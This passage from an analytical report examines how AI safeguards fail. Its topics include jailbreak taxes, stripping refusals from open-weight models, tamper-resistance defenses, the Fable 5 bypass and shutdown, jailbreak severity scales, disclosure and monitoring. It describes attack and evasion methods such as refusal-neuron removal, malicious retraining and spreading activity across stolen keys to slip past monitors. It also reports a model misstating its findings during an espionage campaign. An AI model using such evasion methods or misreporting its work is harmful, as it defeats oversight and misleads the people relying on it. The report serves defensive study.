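The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92 percent across eight jailbreaks. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 normally solved 94 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, so a 92 percent tax would reduce that to about 8 percent. Jailbreaks that succeeded equally often could have very different taxes. Nikolić and colleagues also reworded mathematics problems to trigger the existing safety training of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that test, the tax reached 26 percent.

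A high jailbreak tax makes a failure less severe, though nobody designed it to. It protects hosted models more than open-weight ones, because anyone with a model's parameters can retrain it to undo its refusals, and in the same study this reduced accuracy only slightly.

Jailbreaks can make a model less capable, but this protection has nearly disappeared for the strongest hosted models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice questions in biology and other sciences. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7 percent. The jailbreak they consider strongest against deployed classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2 percent.

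Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models fared no better, but they compared only three sizes of Llama 3.1. Many of the jailbreaks in the later study disguise the request, and Zhu and colleagues trace much of the difference between Claude models to whether the model can still understand it, which a stronger model is better able to do.

Jailbroken models still lose some performance on harder work. Across the models, the average loss was 21.8 percent on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 percent on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary trial on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40 percent. Planning an attack is probably closer to that task than to a multiple-choice test, so the averages may understate the loss from a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues still recommend that safety cases for the most capable models not rely on a meaningful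 loss. Their recommendation affects calculations like Clymer and colleagues', in which a developer gets credit for answers that are less helpful than the unguarded model's.

The worst case for an open-weight model is an attacker who removes its refusals and then trains it to be better at causing harm. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried this at OpenAI before the company released its gpt-oss models. They assumed an attacker with expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. Further training cut the refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero and preserved the larger model's general capabilities. They then trained it specifically in biology and hacking.

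The altered model improved considerably in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing, but gained little in hacking, where the original had never refused the test tasks. Across OpenAI's own tests, it scored below o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model at that level can meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal safety group agreed the altered model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI released the gpt-oss models.

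This is the kind of pre-mitigation evaluation that Bowen and colleagues called for. Its result was reassuring because the one model tested in 2025 had limited ability, and open-weight models have improved since. According to Nexairi, the evaluators of Kimi K2.5 found its potentially dangerous capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic protects with classifiers. In Wallace and colleagues' study, no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The trade outlet Forkast reports that Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The tests differ, so the results don't measure progress precisely, but the newer model can clearly do more damage without its refusals.

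Part of the case for releasing gpt-oss was that it added little to what other open-weight models could already do. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single step looking large.

### Attempts to make the failure gentler

If refusals fail because a model cannot recover from a bad start, one remedy is to train it to recover. Qi and colleagues did this with example answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. Lyu and colleagues extended the idea to harmful text at any point in an answer, and compared both methods with ordinary refusal training on Llama 2's chat model. They report the percentage of harmful answers after a short or a long stretch of harmful text.

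| Training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | At a random point, 25 tokens | At a random point, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Recovery from a bad start | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Recovery from any point | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Both recovery methods used stretches of 50 tokens in training, so the 100-token tests went beyond what the model had trained on. Protection weakened in those tests but did not collapse, which is a small, literal example of graceful degradation. In this later testing, Qi and colleagues' method worked well on the failure it was built for and less well on a closely related one. The newer method also reduced the success rates of four other published attacks, and the rate for the most effective of them fell from 34.5 to 2.5 percent.

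Other work suggests that developers could do more to limit harm after a harmful answer has begun. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training method suppresses harmful text late in an answer 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that signs of harm inside a model become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, so developers might be able to use them to stop the answer midway.

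Refusals can also be concentrated in a small part of the network. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes earlier findings that a few thousand of a model's neurons, its basic computing units, carry much of its refusal behavior, and that disabling them barely affects its other abilities. The designers of the D825 ruled out this kind of critical part without a backup in 1962. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gradually switched those neurons off during further training, so that the rest of the network had to take over refusing. Attacks that disable refusal neurons then became much less effective, even when they disabled three times as many. However, the method is not meant to resist malicious retraining, which anyone with the parameters can use instead.

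The self-degraded defense is meant to make a model useless to an attacker who retrains it, rather than to prevent the retraining. *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer harmful requests with well-written text on an unrelated subject. A question about bullying a child might get a short biography of J. K. Rowling. Malicious retraining makes the model less likely to give these answers. Chen and colleagues argue that the model then loses general ability too, because the answers are good general prose. Retraining for harmless purposes should leave that ability intact.

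In the first results, the unprotected Llama 2 chat model gave answers with the highest harm rating 80 percent of the time after malicious retraining, and the protected one never did. The protected model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 47 to 29 percent, and guessing would score about 25 percent. For comparison, Chen and colleagues tested Qi and colleagues' deeper refusals, which slowed the loss of protection but did not prevent it. The model with those refusals gave answers with the highest harm rating 42.7 percent of the time under the heaviest retraining.

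The self-degraded defense failed in later testing. Hossain and colleagues applied it to newer models, and after malicious tampering, two of them had average harmfulness scores within 0.04 of those of the undefended versions. The two tampered models kept at least 90% of their general-knowledge scores, so the tampering had not caused the collapse in ability that the defense was meant to cause. Even an attacker who ruins one copy can start again from the original and try something else.

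Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A Few Steps Further* by continuing the same attack for longer. They tested six defenses, including the self-degraded one, on four models at three training speeds. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than at release. On Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, the six defended models finished at 0.515 to 0.527 on the same 0-to-1 scale, and the undefended one at 0.528.

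There were exceptions. One defense kept harmfulness below 0.07 on one model throughout, though that model was noticeably less capable from the start. In several other runs, the attacker made the model more harmful only by making it less capable. No run was repeated, so small differences between defenses mean little. The general problem is that a developer commits to a defense before release, and attackers then decide how long to train.

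### The five questions in each setting

Refusal training leaves a model's abilities in place, so the size of the failure depends on what the model can do. With the strongest hosted models, a jailbreak now gets answers of nearly full quality for as long as it keeps working and the classifiers around the model let it through. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model keeps nearly all of its ability and can use it indefinitely.

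A jailbreak of a hosted model may be narrow, but stripping refusals from an open-weight model usually removes them across many subjects at once. Only one skilled person needs to do this, because others can download the result. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models are already public.

Developers of hosted models have some chance of noticing a failure, partly because they can pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. Some of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested came from Anthropic's program for paying such outsiders. The developer of an open-weight model normally doesn't learn of a failure, because the misuse happens on someone else's computer. The person running the model may not notice either. Hossain and colleagues found that retraining on harmless material also made models more harmful, so a company that adapts a model for its own customers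 could weaken the refusals by accident.

Hosted and open-weight models differ most in how far their developers can repair them. The developer of a hosted model can retrain it for every user, although Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that training against one kind of failure carries over only partly to others. The developer of an open-weight model can't retrain the copies other people hold. Kimi K3's parameters became public on July 27, 2026, according to Forkast, and copies of the model will keep working whatever Moonshot does next.

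The main side effect of repairing a hosted model with heavier refusal training is that the model can start refusing harmless requests. Some defenses for open-weight models have much larger side effects. One that Hossain and colleagues tested reduced the model's general-knowledge score from about 45 to 18 percent before any attack. A high refusal rate can also give a developer false confidence and lead it to publish parameters that it would otherwise have kept on its own computers.

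## Layered safeguards: the shutdown of Claude Fable 5

The developer of a hosted model can place safeguards between the model and its users, so it doesn't have to rely on refusals alone. In June 2026, researchers bypassed one such set of safeguards, and a US government order then led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5, its newest public model, for about eighteen days.

### From release to shutdown

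On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for general use, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes its safeguards as the strongest the company had applied to any model. Safeguards mattered because the model was good at hacking. According to Kahn (2026), Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability.

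Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

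Early on Friday evening, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

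### The safety margin and the fallback model

Anthropic designed the safeguards assuming that some jailbreaks would succeed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to detect and stop any that worked. Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and ran safety classifiers alongside it. It also kept customers' data for 30 days so that staff could study jailbreaks.

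In a fuller account published after the model's return, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited uses include ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. High-risk dual use covers work that both criminals and professional testers do, such as writing exploits. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other models can already find, and benign use includes debugging and installing patches. The classifiers are meant to block every prohibited or high-risk request, but they also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and it made Fable 5's margin larger than any earlier model's.

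A margin limits the harm a jailbreak can do. In a simplified example, suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and serious harm begins at 70. If the classifier blocks everything above 40, the margin is 30 points wide. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 20 points will then let through requests with a true score of up to 60, none of which is seriously harmful. If the classifier blocked only requests above 70, the same jailbreak would let through requests with a true score of up to 90. On a harm curve, the margin keeps H low when x is small. However, it also blocks harmless requests that score between 40 and 70.

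In the example, a jailbreak disguises every request by the same small amount, but some jailbreaks disguise one dangerous request very well and don't disguise others. Anthropic calls these narrow harmful jailbreaks and typically rates them low to moderate in severity, because the attacker gets only one kind of help. A margin gives little protection against a universal jailbreak, so safety then depends on how hard the jailbreak is to find and how soon someone notices its use.

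When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable model. After the June episode, blocked cybersecurity requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. Like the fail-soft mode of the 1960s air traffic computers, this fallback provides a reduced service instead of none. A false alarm therefore does less harm, so a developer can set a wider safety margin.

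When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model, because it feared that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

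### What the bypass released

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. These results suggest that the bypass gave attackers almost no new capability.

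The company had an interest in that result, but outsiders reached a similar view. Kahn describes an open letter in which about 100 cybersecurity professionals opposed the controls. They wrote that several other models could review code for flaws in much the same way, and that AI had been producing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year.

Anthropic classed the bypass as minor, meaning that it reached into the safety margin or slightly beyond. By the company's own categories, it went slightly beyond on the one occasion when the model wrote an exploit, because writing exploits is high-risk dual use, which Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. This did no apparent harm because the exploit was easy, but a margin can't guarantee that any exploit that gets past it will be easy.

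Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. That figure measures nominal effectiveness against one known technique and does not predict how the classifier will perform against the next bypass. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, and the number matters because attacks are rare. If one coding request in 10,000 were an attack, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000 would interrupt about ten harmless requests for every attack.

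The blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could reproduce Amazon's results. So for this technique, the repair seems to have changed which model answers but not much about what an attacker can learn. It may still have been worth making because it ended the shutdown.

### The arguments over the order

The government has made little of its reasoning public, and Anthropic says the letter imposing the controls gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, whose account Nolan reports, Amodei refused and the administration acted reluctantly. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none had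 passed the level of ability that Mythos set.

According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had revoked that access without needing the threat. Nolan also relays a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using Amazon's jailbreak, but nobody has made the evidence public.

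The government's position was more reasonable than it seems from the bypass alone. Only the safeguards kept users from having Fable 5 find several vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. Officials had about a day to judge how far the bypass reached, and the company telling them it was minor had the most to lose from a shutdown.

Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a rule requiring a model's withdrawal over a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. The two sides also disagree about what happened on June 12. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position was to do nothing, while the source close to the company said it never refused to resolve the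 issue. An Anthropic source said officials called at 1 p.m. and, without describing the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down.

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped write international standards for reporting software flaws, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the requests that worked were ordinary defensive ones. She also argues that a developer can't remove the ability to answer them without making the model worse at protecting software, and that attackers would still have foreign and open-weight models that US export controls can't reach. Moussouris told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

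She was right that a repair would have drawbacks, since the new classifier does interfere with routine coding. Her argument about risk is weaker, because a model has to find a program's flaws to help defend it, and an attacker can use the same findings. The case against the order therefore depends more on the weaker models' results than on whether the requests were innocent.

Other critics think Anthropic oversold the safeguards. The source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident" and should have fixed the problem or paused access. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, and concludes that any vendor promising a jailbreak-proof model is promising something impossible.

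Anthropic had said at launch that full resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. It claimed that the safeguards left Fable 5 with no ability to attack that other models lacked, and Amazon's findings don't contradict this if Haiku 4.5 could produce an equivalent exploit. Vassilev's proof shows that a bypass always exists, but how gracefully safeguards degrade depends on how much a bypass releases and how long it takes to find. Many users complained instead that the safeguards were too strict. For example, Resilient Cyber's writer asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks and was redirected to Opus 4.8.

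### Which failed less gracefully

The government's order failed less gracefully than the safeguard. The bypass provided a little help of a kind already available elsewhere, while the order cut off service completely for hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had no interest in hacking. The government meant to restrict only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not comply without shutting the model down, so one breach stopped everyone, as at Seattle-Tacoma airport.

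Less drastic steps were available. CNAS recommends matching the response to the severity of the jailbreak, starting with a patch and moving up to broader changes to the safeguards, then restricting access to verified users, and finally cutting off public access. Anthropic could probably also have sent every cybersecurity request to a weaker model for a few days, as it already did with nearly all biology requests. The two sides had not agreed on such a step in advance, and Mengesha's proposed registry of response plans would fill that gap.

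This judgment benefits from hindsight. If Amazon's method had unlocked all of Mythos's capabilities, eighteen days without Fable 5 would have been a minor loss. The shutdown erred on the side of blocking access, and the government could reverse it, unlike a successful attack on a power grid. A short pause on June 12 was defensible given what officials knew. The length of the shutdown is harder to justify, because Anthropic pointed out that same day that other public models could find the same flaws.

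Some of the damage may outlast the shutdown. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. European politicians took the order as proof that their countries depend on technology that Washington can turn off overnight.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates each jailbreak on four axes.

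| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of that gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works in one or two tries |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

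The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise assessors may raise the calculated level, for example if no repair is likely soon, but may not lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports Anthropic's examples, in which a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4 and a textbook example of a common database attack rates CJS-0.

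Anthropic also uses Log4Shell as an example, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month before any other tool could, the jailbreak's capability gain would have been high. Its breadth would have been zero if it found only that flaw, but assessors could still have raised the final level, because the rules allow this for a severe, hard-to-find flaw in widely deployed software. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that found it would have no capability gain and would rate CJS-0, however easy it was to use.

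By the same reasoning, Amazon's bypass would rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. On June 12, a scale like this could have focused the two sides' argument on whether other models could do the same. It would not have settled the argument, because someone would still have to choose and test the comparison models.

The moving baseline also means that the same dangerous answer gets a lower rating as ordinary models improve, even though it can do just as much harm. Wallace and colleagues' warning about a series of small steps applies here too.

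Resilient Cyber's criticism comes from experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and was the model for Anthropic's proposal. US agencies used to set repair deadlines by that score, but the government has replaced that practice, partly because the score doesn't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. A jailbreak rating could similarly fail to reflect where a technique is used, though the same technique is far more dangerous in an AI agent with access to a company's systems than in a customer service chatbot. CNAS's rival proposal comes closer to covering this, because one of its four axes is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long task that the model carries out on its own.

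Resilient Cyber also doubts that companies should own the scale that grades their products. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. This would move the grading from one company to an industry body, though one still made up of AI companies.

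### How long experts need

Amazon's bypass was narrow, and a universal jailbreak would test the safeguards much harder. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 figures, experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in a model released six months later. According to CNAS, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, and for Fable 5 it developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so it evidently did not count the institute's as one.

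These times depend on the attackers' tools as well as the safeguards. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on its defenses without finding a universal jailbreak. The next month, the institute published an automated method that CNAS describes as the strongest yet. A developer that measured its safeguards in January would therefore have had an outdated figure by March. The institute's experts are also much faster than most attackers, so what takes them six hours could take someone else weeks.

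Safeguards also differ widely between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. An attacker who fails with one model can try another, so weak safeguards on one model limit the protection that strong safeguards on another can provide, at least for tasks the less protected model can do. A model that resists jailbreaking in one test may also still be vulnerable. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

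Jailbreaks still sometimes work on newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, it was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and nobody intervened, at least one of 50 would succeed about half the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and about 95 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a developer also needs to notice repeated attempts and close the account.

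### Why reported jailbreaks may go unrepaired

A developer can repair a hosted model only after it learns of the problem and accepts that there is one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this process often fails. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks independently.

Many developers offer no official way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from the programs outsiders use to report security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted proof that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google says it doesn't run a program for reporting jailbreaks because fixing them requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute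 this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Participants must sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission, and Anthropic's restriction applies even after the jailbreak is fixed. It is therefore unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the others. The companies also grade the reports themselves, using unpublished criteria, and a company that has boasted of surviving outside tests has a reason to grade a finding as minor. Fear of lawsuits may further discourage disclosure, since a record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence.

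After the shutdown, Anthropic set up a more open program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. However, the program pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since biological jailbreaks are no less dangerous.

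One proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports of jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard, and notify the affected companies and the government at the same time. Researchers would keep the details secret for a limited period while the companies made repairs. Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. A clearinghouse might have changed the Fable 5 case, in which the White House had only hours to judge the report and it is still unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. But a clearinghouse can't force a company to make repairs, and a group that wants to use a jailbreak won't report it.

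### The five questions

The size of a failure depends on how many layers a jailbreak defeats and how far it gets beyond the margin. Fable 5's known failures were small, but a universal jailbreak could cause a much larger one because the underlying model has Mythos's abilities.

Users of a hosted model all face much the same classifiers, so any of them can use a published jailbreak until a repair blocks it for everyone. Amazon's technique was easy to reproduce but did not extend to more harmful tasks.

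The failure became known because a friendly company found it and told the authorities. A hostile group would have kept quiet, and Anthropic would have had to find the misuse in its 30 days of stored data. Anthropic has since promised that staff will monitor the main channels for reported jailbreaks around the clock.

Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new classifier and return the model to service. It has now committed to starting preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

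Side effects were the worst part of this failure. The shutdown took a tool away from the people who repair software, and the classifier that ended the shutdown still blocks some of their harmless requests. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while the flaws remain for attackers to find.

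## Monitoring users and monitoring a model's reasoning

Monitoring is meant to catch what refusals and classifiers miss. It prevents harm only if the person or program it alerts acts before the harm is complete. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute adds that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

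Developers monitor both users' activity and models' written reasoning. The obvious argument that monitoring degrades gracefully is that it leaves records people can review after a missed alarm. This argument is much stronger for monitoring users than for monitoring reasoning.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) says the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes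 reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

The model's refusals had already failed because the operators had misled it about the purpose of the work. Each task looked legitimate on its own, so checking single requests could reveal little. The sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second, eventually triggered detection.

By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. At one technology company, it had Claude search databases, extract data and sort the results by their value as intelligence. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed its access to victims' networks to other teams for longer-term spying. Banning the group's Claude accounts would not remove those teams from the networks. Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't work out how long detection took, the figure they would most need to judge the monitoring.

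With these records, investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they identified them, notifying affected organizations and working with the authorities. They could reconstruct each phase of the attack and estimate how much of it people had done. They also learned that Claude had hampered the attackers by overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building prototypes of systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The developer of an open-weight model could have done almost none of this, because it would have had no records.

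Anthropic's records covered only Claude, so the company could not see what the group did with other models. Cisco Talos has reported that some banned groups move to models they run themselves.

### Cases from 2026

Within months, one person ran a campaign of similar breadth. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who used Claude in the spring of 2026 to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, and the activist broke into at least 14. The activist stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including party donor and member records, and built a search engine on hidden websites where visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

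The campaign ran for a month entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the attacker's requests were mixed in with the customers' own. This weakens both the alarms and the records, because the records attribute the attacker's activity to innocent customers. Anthropic eventually disrupted the campaign, but it can't make the published information private again.

Other attackers in the same report worked much faster. One breach of a software company took hours from first access to bulk theft, and another attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A monitor that needs days of sustained activity to raise an alarm can't prevent a theft that fast, although it can reduce the number of later victims. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer could take a month to respond because its attackers needed months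 to do harm.

Monitoring worked better against slow harms. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency that was using Claude to write their articles. Anthropic removed the account after the sites had published at least 8,913 articles but before they had built a real audience. Propaganda takes time to attract readers, and a company whose model writes the articles can see them before anyone else does.

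Even when a developer's records contain evidence of misuse, someone has to notice it. Anthropic first identified a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from an outside research group. The operation was broadcasting daily on local radio and had used Claude for tasks ranging from news scripts to contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president. Much of the evidence was presumably already in Anthropic's records before the tip.

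### Too many alerts

One reason a company can overlook evidence it already holds is that its monitor raises more alerts than its staff can read. Suppose a model handles a million sessions in a week, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor flags 90 percent of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones, which sounds respectable. The number of each kind of alert is then:

True alerts: 0.90 × 100 = 90

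False alerts: 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If the staff can investigate 1,000 alerts a week and choose them at random, they will find about nine of the 100 malicious sessions, so the 90 percent detection rate becomes 9 percent in practice. If traffic then doubles while the staff stays the same size, they will still find about nine, but out of 200.

On a harm curve, this failure is gradual, which is normally a good sign. But testing the monitor would not reveal it, because the monitor would score as well after the traffic doubled as before. To notice the decline, a developer would have to track how many alerts its staff leave unread.

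The same arithmetic applies to a classifier that blocks requests in real time, but its false alarms fall on users, who complain, while a monitor's false alarms use up reviewers' time. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, about one alert in 12 would be real, and at 0.01 percent, nearly half would be. But a monitor that raises fewer false alarms usually catches fewer malicious sessions too.

Monitoring accounts instead of single sessions can help more. Suppose every account has 50 sessions, and the 100 malicious sessions come from two accounts. The monitor will flag about 45 sessions in each of those accounts, but an average of half a session in each innocent one. If staff investigate only accounts with at least five flags, they will almost certainly find both attackers and will investigate only about three innocent accounts. This probably explains why sustained activity exposed the espionage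 group when its individual tasks did not.

That calculation assumes that false alarms are spread randomly across users. But a professional security tester would set off the monitor repeatedly, because the work resembles an attack. The calculation also assumes that an attacker keeps using the same account. If the 100 malicious sessions came from 100 different accounts or stolen keys, each account or key would raise at most one flag, and the method would find none of them.

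Anthropic doesn't publish its alert rates. It does report that it banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after identifying them through automated safeguards and staff investigations. It also says it used an analysis of these accounts to improve its detection of the most dangerous actors. This shows that records help with repair, but it is little evidence of how good the monitoring is, because nobody knows how many accounts it missed.

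The same uncertainty applies when monitoring finds no misuse. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber operations on its Fable or Mythos models, and notes that the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful tasks. The safeguards may well be the reason, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if its monitoring had missed every such operation.

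### Why written reasoning can be evidence

Reading a model's written reasoning, usually called its chain of thought, seems to give earlier warning than watching its actions. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious so that the developer can block the action or examine it more closely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint position paper by researchers from several leading AI companies, universities and institutes, explains when this should work.

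One reason to trust written reasoning is that a model may need it. Most leading models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. Later layers can send results back to earlier ones only through the text. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform therefore has to pass through the written reasoning, which serves as working memory. If serious harms require long planning, some of that planning should appear in writing.

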